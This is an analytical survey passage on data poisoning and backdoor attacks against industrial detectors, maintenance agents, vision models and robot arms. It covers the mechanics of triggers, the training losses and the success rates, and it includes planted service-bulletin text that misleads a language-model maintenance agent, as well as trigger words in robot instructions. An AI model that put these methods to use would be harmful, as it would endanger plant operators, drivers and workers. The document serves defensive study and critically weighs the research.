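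The follow-up by Kravchik and colleagues reversed much of this. They selected seven attacks on water-level sensors and gave the detector three or four related signals each time. Interpolation hid all seven attacks when the autoencoder processed two moments at a time. With longer sequences, interpolation hid six, although one of them needed up to 39 stretches of poisoned readings. Attacks that changed the level slowly were the easiest to hide.

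Two attacks on the first tank allow a fairly direct comparison of the two studies, because the detector used the same four signals, a sequence length of two and a limit of 0.2 in both. In the first study, the researchers could not hide these attacks even at a quarter of the normal range. In the second, they hid them at the full range with only one or two stretches of poisoned readings. The most likely explanation is that they changed how they built the attacks. The original attack recordings contain only the false values, so the true sensor readings during the attacks are unknown. For the second study, the researchers applied the same manipulations to normal recordings, where the true values are known. Linked sensors probably make poisoning harder, but the evidence that they stop it is weak.

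Many of the attacks needed more poisoned data than original training data, and ordinary drift could undo the poisoning before the attacker finished. Lowering the limit to 0.1 blocked some attacks, and on this dataset it could go down to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Longer sequences also helped, but they lowered the detection score by 2 to 4%. In a test on an artificial signal, two detectors with different sequence lengths ran side by side. Hiding one attack took 8 poisoned samples against the first detector, 5 against the second and 62 against both together. Both studies worked only with data, so neither shows that an attacker could sustain the poisoning on a running plant.

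### A backdoor in a power-grid fault detector

A backdoor can be limited to hiding faults that carry a trigger, whereas gradual poisoning changes what a detector accepts from everyone. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) tested a backdoor on a simulated power network with 123 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. The network is a standard engineering model of local distribution at 4.16 kilovolts, and the simulated faults were voltages that rose too high or dropped too low.

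The detector represents the state of the network as a graph and picks the written description that fits it best, such as one for normal operation or for a particular fault. The attacker's trigger generator is an autoencoder that makes small changes to the readings. During training, the attacker runs some fault-free data through it and keeps the correct "no fault" label, so the detector learns to associate those changes with normal operation. Later, the attacker runs the readings from a real fault through the same generator, and the detector reports that nothing is wrong.

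The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary data from 87% to 84%, averaged over poisoning rates of 10, 20 and 30%. An operator could easily miss a drop that small, particularly in a detector that was already wrong 13% of the time. In tests with poisoning rates from 10 to 40%, the detector got worse at recognising triggered faults as the rate rose, and Jean and Kuniyilh report that the attack worked even at 10%.

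The attack requires very strong access, though. The attacker takes part in training, receives information about the model's errors and controls the trigger generator. The attacker must also control some devices on the network to alter readings before the detector receives them. A dishonest supplier might have all this access, but an outsider who can only falsify readings from a few sensors would not.

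The experiment also doesn't show how much the backdoor itself contributes, because Jean and Kuniyilh compare the clean and backdoored detectors only on ordinary data. The generator learns to push readings towards the "no fault" description, so it might fool a clean detector too.

### Wearing out equipment without an alarm

An attacker who can interfere with a plant's messages may not need to poison any training data. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (*Baiting AI*, 2026) trained an attacker to wear out valves and spoil a product without being detected. They built a liquid-mixing process around a real Siemens controller and industrial network equipment, while most earlier work of this kind ran only in simulation.

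The attack works by delaying messages between the controller and the valves and sensors. A command to close a filling valve might arrive slightly late, for instance, so that the tank receives too much of one liquid. Badly timed commands also make the valves work harder and wear out sooner. Two learned policies share the job. A scheduler decides when to interfere and how long the delay should be, and a disturber decides which messages to hold back. Reinforcement learning trains both with a reward of this form:

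reward = α × disturbance to the process + β × (1 − detectability)

The weights α and β set the balance between damage and stealth. A large delay may do more immediate harm, but it lowers the reward if it is easy to detect.

Pasikhani and colleagues tested the attack against five types of neural-network detector and measured recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches. Recall fell by 17 to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29 to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. A detector that normally caught 95 of 100 attacks would still catch about 67 to 79 of them against an uninformed attacker. The loss is serious, but an attacker who must interfere hundreds of times to wear out a valve would probably be caught eventually.

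The tests did not include detectors that check physical relationships, such as whether a tank level matches the valve commands. Those detectors might well detect late commands. The researchers also expect the method to work better on mixing, dosing and filtration than on fast-moving machinery, where a delay of even milliseconds can be noticeable.

They reuse the trained attacker to produce examples that strengthen the detectors. Mustafa and colleagues tried a similar defence on the SWaT data. They trained classifiers on normal readings and 112,480 altered attack samples, and reported 95% accuracy on the recorded attacks. However, 88% of the test records were normal, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would have scored 88%. The altered samples also came from the recordings they used for testing, so the result is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar attacks.

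### Changing a maintenance forecast

Maintenance models estimate a machine's remaining useful life, the number of operating cycles before it is likely to fail. In newer systems, an agent built on a language model reads this forecast, looks up the procedure in a manual and issues a work order. An attacker can falsify the sensor readings used to make the forecast or plant instructions in a document the agent will read.

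*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested both attacks and a defence on simulated jet engine data. Without protection, one fixed pattern of small changes to the sensor readings moved the forecast by 65 cycles on average and turned 70% of the healthy cases into orders for immediate maintenance. An attacker could prepare this pattern in advance and use it on any engine in the dataset.

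ConfGuard checks the forecast against a physical rule. Remaining life can't rise without a repair, and it falls by at most one cycle for every cycle the engine runs. If recent forecasts put an engine at 80 cycles, it should have about 75 left five cycles later. ConfGuard would send a forecast of 30 or 110 to a person. When the only check was whether the forecast lay in a plausible range, a hidden attack could cause a false alarm in 52.9% of healthy cases. ConfGuard reduced this to 4.6%, and sent 2.7% of ordinary cases to a person.

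Those figures apply to an attacker with only one attempt. A patient attacker who kept every step within the permitted range could still cause false alarms in 63.8% of healthy cases because, as in the pressure example, each accepted value becomes part of the reference for the next one. Using a human inspection every 25 cycles as the reference lowered the rate to 48.0%, but an inspection every 50 cycles raised it to 65.5% because the reference became too old to match the engine's condition closely.

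Planted text, such as a false service bulletin calling for immediate replacement, needs a different check because an agent can report the correct remaining life and still order the wrong work. ConfGuard uses a fixed rule to work out from the forecast whether the engine needs maintenance now, an inspection or nothing, and it rejects any order that disagrees. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter language model, planted text changed the urgency to what the attacker wanted in 29% of cases when the only defence was a prompt, and in none with the check. The zero follows from the design, because the check rejects exactly the kind of change that the researchers count as a success. The check barely protects the rest of the order. Text that targeted the part number, technician or date still succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 18% without ConfGuard.

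Used alone, the urgency check also raised the sensor attack's success rate from 54% to 88%. Without it, the language model had sometimes ordered a harmless inspection, but the check made the model follow the false forecast instead. With both checks in place, the attack succeeded 12% of the time.

### Suppressed alarms and false alarms

After a suppressed alarm, the fault continues and nobody knows to look for it. A false alarm leads to an inspection or a stoppage, but staff can check the machine and find that it works. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that a missed engine failure costs $50,000 and unnecessary maintenance costs $200. At those prices, one missed failure in every 1,000 decisions costs as much as unnecessary maintenance in 250 of them. However, a false alarm that stops a whole production line could cost far more than $200.

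In the experiment, the cheaper error, making a healthy engine look worn, was also much easier to cause than making a worn engine look healthy. The strongest sensor attack typically lowered a forecast by 67 cycles but could raise one by only about 9. This imbalance is specific to the forecasting model tested, and another model might have the opposite weakness.

False alarms can still lead to missed faults. Operators switch off condition monitoring because of nuisance alarms, according to Arunkumar and colleagues, and a real fault then raises no alarm. ConfGuard is exposed to this problem because it sends suspicious cases to people. An attacker who triggered its checks made it hand over 96.1% of decisions to staff, at about $43 each in staff time. Such an attack is easy to notice. The researchers suggest treating an unusual rise in handovers across a fleet as a sign of attack, but they have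 not tested how reliably this works.

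## Backdoors: behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present

In the power-grid fault detector, the trigger was a set of small changes to sensor readings. Most backdoor research concerns cameras, where the trigger can be a sticker, an everyday object or a spot of laser light.

### How a model learns the shortcut

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them the label the model should produce whenever it sees the trigger. Training then minimises two losses together:

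total loss = L_clean(θ) + λ × L_trigger(θ)

L_clean is the average loss on ordinary examples with correct labels. L_trigger is the average loss on examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. The weight λ sets how much the triggered examples count. Training with λ = 0 produces an ordinary model. A higher λ makes the backdoor more reliable but may reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

An attacker who only supplies data can't set λ directly. If the training set has 900 clean and 100 poisoned images, and each image counts equally, λ is 100/900, or about 0.11. The attacker can raise it only by poisoning more images, while someone who controls the training can choose any value.

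A very small model shows why the backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour alone. Suppose a sign reader computes this score and answers "stop" if it is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative:

score = s + v × t

Here s depends on the sign itself and is 4 for a typical stop sign, t is 1 if the sign has a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise, and v is a parameter that starts at 0. The poisoned examples are stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit", so training pushes v down, say to −9. A stop sign with a sticker now scores 4 − 9 = −5 and the model labels it "speed limit", while a stop sign without a sticker still scores 4.

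Training on clean images can't undo this, because their t is 0, so v has no effect on their loss. In a real network, the same parameters handle both clean images and the trigger, so the two tasks can interfere a little.

Backdoors interfere much more with a model's normal predictions when the trigger is also common in clean data. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) tested models that predict where road users will go, using the position of another car as the trigger. The unpoisoned model's predictions were off by 3.5 m on average. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the average error was 5.6 m when the trigger was a car in front and 5.9 m when it was a car behind, because the model could not distinguish the triggered scenes from ordinary traffic.

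### BadNets and the stop sign

Backdoor research on neural networks began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Its first experiments used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as one of the triggers. The network output the attacker's chosen label for more than 99% of triggered digits, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

They then trained a detector on 8,612 US road images with three classes of sign: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted a trigger onto signs in the training images, scaled it to the sign, and relabelled the stop signs as speed limit signs.

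| Model | Clean accuracy, average of classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 5 points with the yellow square and by 12 with the bomb. A developer who checked each class separately might have noticed a problem but probably would not have identified it.

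In another version, the yellow square made the model choose any wrong class, and accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. The model without the backdoor scored 82.0% on signs with the same square and 90.0% on clean signs. So the square causes some errors just by covering part of the sign, but the backdoor accounts for most of the drop.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that a digitally trained backdoor can work on a physical sticker, but the test used one sign and no car, so it doesn't show how often the backdoor would work from a moving vehicle. The researchers found three groups of neurons in the network that responded only when the trigger was present, much like the v × t term in the small model.

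### How triggers have changed

A sticker is an easy trigger for a model to learn, but people can see it and someone has to attach it. Some later triggers are nearly invisible, such as a slight warping of the whole image. Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026) point out in *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* that such warping is hard to recreate in the real world, which limits its use against a camera.

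Ordinary objects avoid that problem. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven off-the-shelf objects as triggers for face recognition. The study had to use new photographs of volunteers with and without each object, because no suitable public dataset existed. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) proposed using existing photographs instead. Large public collections such as ImageNet contain many images that show two kinds of object together, and an attacker can use one kind as the trigger that makes a model misclassify the other. Physical triggers often succeed, but Abbasi and colleagues note that placement, viewpoint and image quality affect how well they work.

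The colour of a trigger also affects how well a backdoor works. *Color Matters* (2026) describes a backdoor in a federated model that classifies hair colour, with a face mask as the trigger. When the attacker wanted black hair classified as blond, a white mask succeeded 91.7% of the time and a black one 84.7%. When the attacker wanted blond hair classified as black, the black mask succeeded 99.9% of the time and the white one 91.3%. The mask closer in colour to the target class worked better in both cases, which suggests that a trigger works best when it already pushes the model slightly towards the wrong answer. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed between 86.5% and 88.9% throughout.

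For cars, a trigger also has to work in different weather. *BadDreamer* (2026) uses a yellow delivery rider as the trigger for video world models, which predict how a driving scene will continue. It inserts the rider into sunny, cloudy, overcast, rainy and night-time clips, with matching light and reflections, so that the model learns to respond to the rider rather than to one kind of lighting.

The trigger can be the way other cars drive. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a particular manoeuvre by surrounding vehicles makes a simulated car turn sharply left. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the backdoor still worked in simulated fog and rain. This was a fairly mild test of bad weather, because the fog removed a random 5% of the points from the car's laser scanner and the rain reduced tyre grip.

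Other researchers have tried to let the attacker control when the trigger appears. *LaserGuider* (2024) uses laser light on traffic signs, because attaching and removing an object requires spending time near the sign and raises the risk of being caught. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink, which glows under ultraviolet light, and reports that the attack worked on physical signs.

### Triggers for object detectors

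With an object detector, the trigger may appear anywhere in the picture at any size. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with a small pattern that was always in the top-left corner. When they moved the pattern to 144 positions across the image, the attack succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. Resizing the pattern also weakened the attack. To overcome this, they photographed a mug from several angles and inserted it into the training images at different sizes and positions. They report that this made the attack 36.62% more effective than earlier methods without harming ordinary accuracy.

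Attackers usually want a detector either to mislabel a triggered object or to miss it completely. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that researchers had overstated their success at mislabelling, because a detector can report one object twice under different labels. With an earlier attack on a detector called FCOS, 99.5% of triggered objects received the attacker's label, but 75.9% also kept the correct one. A car that receives both "speed limit" and "stop" for the same sign might still stop.

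Their own attack adds a penalty to the detector's normal loss:

total loss = detector loss + λ × penalty

penalty = sum of −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

The sum covers every predicted box that closely overlaps a triggered object. Here, z is the model's score for the correct class, τ is a limit, and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The penalty is about 4.0 when z is 4 above the limit and about 0.02 when z is 4 below it. Training therefore lowers this score whenever the trigger is present. On FCOS, the share of triggered objects that kept their correct label fell to 2.8%.

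Two of the three detectors tested on everyday photographs lost about one point on clean images, on a 100-point scale of detection quality. The third, DINO, lost about six, which a careful buyer would probably notice.

Dunnett and colleagues argue that poisoning data alone is too unreliable against object detectors, so they assume an attacker who also controls training. Their results only partly support this. Data-only methods made the FCOS detector miss between 29% and 55% of objects carrying the trigger, compared with 97% for their own attack, BadDet+. On DINO, two data-only methods did as well as BadDet+.

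### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A test set can reveal a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one image per million, and the developer tests the model on 100,000 images. The probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The developer would need about 3 million images to have a 95% chance of including the trigger. Even then, a single wrong answer would look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

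A fleet of cars processes far more images than any test set contains. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so one car would meet this trigger about once every 28 hours of driving, and a thousand cars would together meet it about 36 times an hour. The encounters would come in bunches, since consecutive images show nearly the same scene. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay secret takes a risk by using an everyday object as the trigger, because the object will sometimes activate the backdoor by accident. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used for their trigger was always dark in the clean digit images, which ruled out accidental triggering in that dataset.

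### Planted through the data or by the supplier

An attacker who poisons data depends on someone else to train the model, and the developer may find the poisoned images. A supplier who trains the model avoids both problems. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who specifies the network, provides the training data and receives the trained parameters. The customer accepts the model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on private test images. The supplier can change the data, the training settings or the parameters, as long as the model still reaches that accuracy.

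Dridi and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story about a company that outsources a mushroom-recognition app. A developer at the contractor relabels images of deadly death caps as an edible species whenever they contain a circle in the mushroom's dominant colour. The manager tests the model on images without the circle, finds the promised accuracy and releases the app. Although the story is fictional, the researchers did build the attack, on a widely used detector.

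A backdoor can also arrive in a free pre-trained model that the customer adapts. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored US sign model and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on signs without the trigger, compared with 72.7% for a model adapted from an original without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, with the trigger now causing more mistakes in general instead of one chosen mistake.

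The attacker could strengthen the backdoor by multiplying the inputs to the trigger neurons before publishing the model, but this also lowered accuracy on clean signs. A factor of 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. A factor of 100 reduced it to 30.8% and 59.4%. The paper's abstract gives a 25% average drop in accuracy after retraining, which fits the strengthened version better than the original.

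*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) made the inherited backdoor far more precise. The attacker trains a model on German signs and teaches it to represent any sign with the trigger the same way as a US stop sign. The customer then adapts the model to US signs, which links that representation to the answer "stop". The attack succeeded every time on the customer's model with 16 smartphone photographs of stop signs, and 67.1% of the time on average with just one.

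Customers could at least check that they received the file the supplier published, by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the published one. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of pre-trained models, and found 22 entries without a checksum and one whose checksum did not match its file. The mismatch was probably an innocent oversight, but none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned it, which shows how little users checked. Even a matching checksum gives no protection if the supplier planted the backdoor.

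None of this is evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a real vehicle. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no known poisoning incidents in the media or in earlier research.

### VillainNet: a backdoor in one part of a larger network

A super network is a large neural network that contains many smaller ones, called subnetworks. The model that runs can therefore change from one run to the next, though customers who test a model normally assume it stays the same. The subnetworks share parameters, so a device can switch between them without loading a new model. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm and a faster one in clear weather. One super network can contain up to 10^19 subnetworks.

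Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, asked whether an attacker could put a backdoor into just one subnetwork of a super network. This is difficult because the subnetworks share parameters. When they poisoned a super network in the usual way, the backdoor worked in almost every subnetwork, so a tester could have looked for it in almost any of them. Training only the target subnetwork on poisoned images helped a little, but the backdoor still spread to many others.

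Their solution is to train the other subnetworks to ignore the trigger. At each step, the attacker runs triggered images through the target and through randomly chosen subnetworks, and minimises:

d × (loss of a random subnetwork, with correct labels) + p × (loss of the target subnetwork, with the attacker's label)

The weight p was 3 in the main experiments. The distance d measures, from 0 to 1, how different the random subnetwork is from the target, for instance in the amount of computation it needs. In one model, the smallest subnetwork needs 123 million arithmetic operations per image and the largest needs 445 million. If the largest is the target, a subnetwork with 230 million operations has a distance of (445 − 230) / (445 − 123) = 0.67. One with 430 million has a distance of only 0.05, so training corrects it much less, and the backdoor can spread to it. This helps an attacker who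 wants to backdoor a range of similar subnetworks, since the car may never select the exact target.

The backdoor then activates only when the car is using the target subnetwork and the trigger is in the camera's view. The trigger was a coloured square, as in BadNets. Weather matters only because it might determine which subnetwork the car selects.

The researchers tested two super networks, each on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10 photographs, with six target subnetworks for each combination. Half of the 24 results reached the success rate of about 99% that the paper reports. On traffic signs, only 3 of 12 did, with rates from 75.0% to 99.6%. Accuracy on signs without the trigger stayed around 94 to 96%. The backdoor rarely worked in the smallest, middle and largest subnetworks when they were not the target, but in one CIFAR-10 test it succeeded 72.3% of the time in a non-target subnetwork.

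The 66-fold figure for detection effort comes from tests of one of the two super networks on traffic signs. For each of 12 attacks, the researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks and counted those in which the backdoor was strong enough to detect. They found between 4 and 67, so a tester would need to examine an average of 15 to 250 subnetworks to find one, depending on the attack. The mean of these averages is 66, but two very well-hidden attacks raise it, and the median is about 30. For a 95% chance of finding one, a tester would need roughly three times as many samples as these averages.

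The researchers measured detectability with the attacker's own trigger, which a real tester would not have, so the figure leaves out one difficulty for the defender. But a manufacturer need not sample subnetworks at random. It knows how the car selects them, as the attacker must, so it could test only the ones the car would use.

Georgia Tech's announcement, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, claims much more than the experiments show. It states that the flaw can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, and that attackers could take control of a taxi and threaten to crash it. VillainNet requires a super network, so a car whose model has a fixed structure has no subnetworks to hide the backdoor in. Both models in the study only classify single images, and neither controls steering or brakes. The researchers did not test the attack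 on any production system, and the storm scenario is only an illustration. They acknowledge a practical gap between their work on super networks and a real attack.

The laboratory result looks solid. Oygenblik reports in *villainnet presented at ccs 25* that the conference's code and data reviewers gave the work their badge for reproducible results.

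## Backdoors in robots that learn from demonstrations or follow language

A car's later modules may ignore a misread sign, but in a robot that learned from demonstrations, the model's output is the movement itself.

### How a robot learns a task from recordings

To record a demonstration, a person guides a robot arm through a task by remote control while a computer saves the camera images, the arm's joint positions and the person's commands. A training algorithm then fits a policy to many such recordings, a method known as behavioural cloning. It minimises:

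loss = average gap between the policy's command and the person's command, over all recorded moments

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format in which each command has seven numbers. Three change the position of the robot's hand, three change its angle, and the last closes the gripper (1) or opens it (0). An arm lifting a screw might receive (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) several times, which could mean "up one centimetre, no turning, gripper closed" each time.

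As with a car that learns from human driving, whoever supplies the recording also supplies the labels. An attacker can place an ordinary object at the edge of the table, repeat the task, and change the last number, which controls the gripper, from 1 to 0 halfway through the lift, so that the arm drops the screw. Everything else matches the clean recordings, so the object is the only sign that the gripper should open early, and training turns it into a trigger.

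Developers often get demonstrations from outside sources. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* that large collections are gathered through remote control or crowdsourcing, and that end-to-end training doesn't explicitly check whether a recorded movement makes sense for the task.

### Moving the arm or writing the plan

In a vision-language-action model, one part encodes the camera image, a language model combines it with an instruction such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and a final part produces the robot's command. OpenVLA, one of the first open models of this type, divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and outputs one step per movement, the way a language model outputs words. It then receives a new image and produces the next command.

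A language model can also plan a robot's tasks without controlling its motors. If asked to serve an apple, it writes a list such as "find apple, pick up apple, put apple on cutting board", and separate software carries out each step. A person or a program can read this list before the robot moves, but a vision-language-action model that outputs only commands produces no such list.

Robots that learn from demonstrations and robots that follow language usually use a large pre-trained model adapted to the particular robot. An attacker can poison the demonstrations or example plans used for the adaptation, or plant the backdoor in the pre-trained model before its release. If a language model plans the robot's actions, the attacker may need to plant the backdoor only in the small set of extra parameters that adapts the model to that robot, leaving the language model itself unchanged.

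### Five altered demonstrations on two industrial arms

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported one of the few backdoor tests on commercial industrial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. They used a policy that turns camera images into movements without language instructions. They altered 5 demonstrations, a poisoning rate of 10%, which implies a training set of about 50 demonstrations.

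Each altered demonstration had a trigger object added to an unused area of the table and one meaningful part of the movement rewritten so that the task failed. The rest stayed the same, and the arm had to be able to carry out the new movement. The triggers were objects common in industrial workspaces, which blended into the scene.

In the sorting task, the arm puts grey screws in the left container and black screws in the right. When the trigger is in view, it drops the black screw while lifting it. In the "machinery boxing" task, the arm collects items and places them on a tray by colour, and the trigger makes it drop a roll of blue solder wire. The researchers ran each combination ten times with the trigger and ten times without.

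| Arm | Task | Task completed, no trigger | Attack succeeded, trigger present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FANUC | Colour sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC | Machinery boxing | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm 6 | Colour sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm 6 | Machinery boxing | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since a result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. Across all the trials with the trigger, however, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40, while the arms failed in only 3 of 40 without it, so their ordinary failure rate can't explain the difference. The study doesn't report how well an unpoisoned policy did, so it can't show whether the poisoning reduced performance without the trigger.

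Five demonstrations is far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for language models, but each demonstration, like each document, contains many training examples. Zhang and colleagues call the altered fraction "minute", which describes the length of the rewritten movements better than the share of demonstrations altered (10%). A factory that records its own 50 demonstrations could watch all of them, but one that buys thousands probably couldn't.

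### A wrong movement that breaks no limit

Industrial arms have limits on joint positions, speeds, accelerations, torques and contact forces. If a command exceeds one, the controller may reduce it, reject it or stop the arm. But an arm can open its gripper in mid-air without exceeding any of these limits. It can also put a part in the wrong container or insert a battery backwards with a smooth, gentle movement. Safety functions don't detect this kind of error either, because they don't specify which container is correct.

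Zhang and colleagues argue that this defeats two common kinds of monitoring. The first checks whether a movement stays within physical limits, so it accepts the drop. The second learns what normal scenes and movements look like and flags unusual ones, but it may not flag an everyday object on a workbench.

This is their most important point for factories, and the experiments support part of it. The arms' built-in limits didn't stop them from making the wrong movements. However, the researchers didn't test either kind of additional monitor, so they only inferred that the attack bypasses conventional safety filters. Checking the result could still work. For example, a scale under each container would reveal a missing screw, though only after the arm had dropped it.

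### Cleaning the camera image

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence that removes the trigger from the image before the image reaches the policy. It uses clean recordings to learn which parts of the image matter for the task, such as the screws and containers. It then checks the policy's attention, a measure of which image areas influence its output. If an area outside the task has suspiciously strong influence, the defence replaces those pixels.

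They compared this with fine-tuning the policy on clean demonstrations, using the sorting task and five triggered runs for each method.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, 2% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 4% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 8% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Image cleaning | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With only five runs, a drop from 4 successful attacks to 1 could easily be luck. The change in completed tasks, from none to all five, is much more convincing. In the last row, an attack succeeded in one run, yet the arm completed the task in all five. Perhaps the arm picked the dropped screw up again, or the counts come from separate runs.

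The fine-tuning test may have been mild. If the percentages refer to the original 50 demonstrations, even the largest test used only about four clean ones.

The defence has to keep up with production, so the researchers counted how many cycles the arm completed in ten minutes of continuous work. On a desktop graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX 4090, it completed 31 cycles without the defence and 32 with it. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer designed for use inside machines, it completed 32 without and 29 with. That is a 9% drop, or about two extra seconds per cycle, though the researchers call the slowdown negligible. It would matter on a busy line if it is real, but one ten-minute run isn't enough to tell.

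The defence leaves the task area untouched, so it would miss a trigger on a screw or on the arm. Zhang and colleagues expect such triggers to be less reliable because the moving arm often hides them. They suggest using depth measurements to find objects that don't belong. The defence also doesn't protect against a trigger in a spoken instruction.

### Comparing attacks on vision-language-action models

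An attacker can also put a trigger in a robot's language instructions. Li and colleagues built BackdoorVLA, which makes an arm carry out a whole task of the attacker's choice. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that persists when a customer fine-tunes the model. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) adds a command that suppresses the attack. The reported success rates aren't directly comparable because each team measured success differently.

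| Study | Simulated or recorded scenes | Physical arm | What the rate measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 58.4% | 50% | Runs in which the arm carries out the attacker's whole sequence |
| Zhou and colleagues | 85.9% to 95.3%, depending on the model | 79.8% | How far the trigger reduces success at the normal task |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy | 63% to 71% for the two suppressible versions | No test with a poisoned model | Recorded moments at which the first predicted command is close to the attacker's |

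### Making the arm do a different task

Earlier attacks mostly made the robot arm fail or freeze. Li and colleagues altered 4% of the demonstrations to make the arm perform a specific action instead. They put a popcorn container in the scene, added the word "magic" to the instruction, and replaced the recorded movements with those of another task.

In simulation, the attack succeeded 75.4% of the time on the OpenVLA model, 51.6% on SpatialVLA and 48.2% on π0-fast. Its success rate averaged only 28% on LIBERO-10, a set of varied tasks with few demonstrations each. On OpenVLA, raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased the attack's success rate for that set from 19.2% to 49.4%, but hardly changed its average over all four sets.

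The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time with the word alone, 46.2% with the object alone and 58.4% with both. An attacker might still prefer to require both, because accidental activation would be less likely.

A physical Franka arm running π0-fast was normally told to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained the word "magic", one backdoored model was supposed to make the arm throw a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish, and a second was supposed to make it put the chicken on the plate. The attack worked in half of the trials. The arm completed its normal task only 60% of the time, so its limited skill probably made the attack less reliable too, and the same attack might work more often on a more capable robot.

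Results in simulation can be a poor guide to results on physical robots. TabVLA, an earlier attack that makes the arm open its gripper, succeeded 94% of the time on π0-fast in simulation with a visual trigger, but only 20% of the time on the physical Franka arm.

Simple defences did not work well in simulation. Adding random noise to the image or scrambling the instruction left BackdoorVLA's success rate on OpenVLA at about 76%. Asking another language model to spot suspicious instructions reduced it to 54.7%. Putting a protective sentence before every instruction stopped all the attacks, but also all normal work.

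### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

Customers normally fine-tune a model on their own demonstrations, which can erase a backdoor. BadVLA, an earlier attack, makes the arm fail when a trigger appears. In Li and colleagues' simulations, its average attack success rate was at least 98% for each model. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data reduced the rate to 31.7% on OpenVLA, although they used a stricter measure of success.

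To find which parts of the model fine-tuning barely changes, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and recorded how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce the commands and read the arm's joint positions. The researchers then trained the backdoor into the stable parts while keeping the others fixed, with a blue mug as the trigger. Finally, they fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean demonstrations, as a customer would.

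The location made a large difference on OpenVLA:

- Backdoor in the stable parts: 95.3% after fine-tuning
- Backdoor spread over the whole model: 42.2%
- Backdoor in the parts that change most: 10.8%

In these simulations, the model completed about 95% of tasks without the mug and 3% with it. The attack also worked on two other models, with success rates of 85.9% and 91.7%.

The 79.8% on a physical Franka arm is less impressive than it sounds. Zhou and colleagues calculate each rate as:

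attack success = (1 − T / T₀) × (C / C₀)

T is how often the backdoored model completes the task with the trigger present, and C is how often it does so without the trigger. T₀ and C₀ are the same rates for a normal model. For knocking over a bottle, this gives (1 − 8/45) × 44/46 = 78.6%.

Across three tasks, the backdoored arm succeeded an average of 28.3% of the time without the mug and 5.3% with it. The mug clearly lowered the success rate, but the arm failed so often without it that its owner might never notice the connection. The measure also counts any failure, so it doesn't show how often the arm made the movement the attacker chose.

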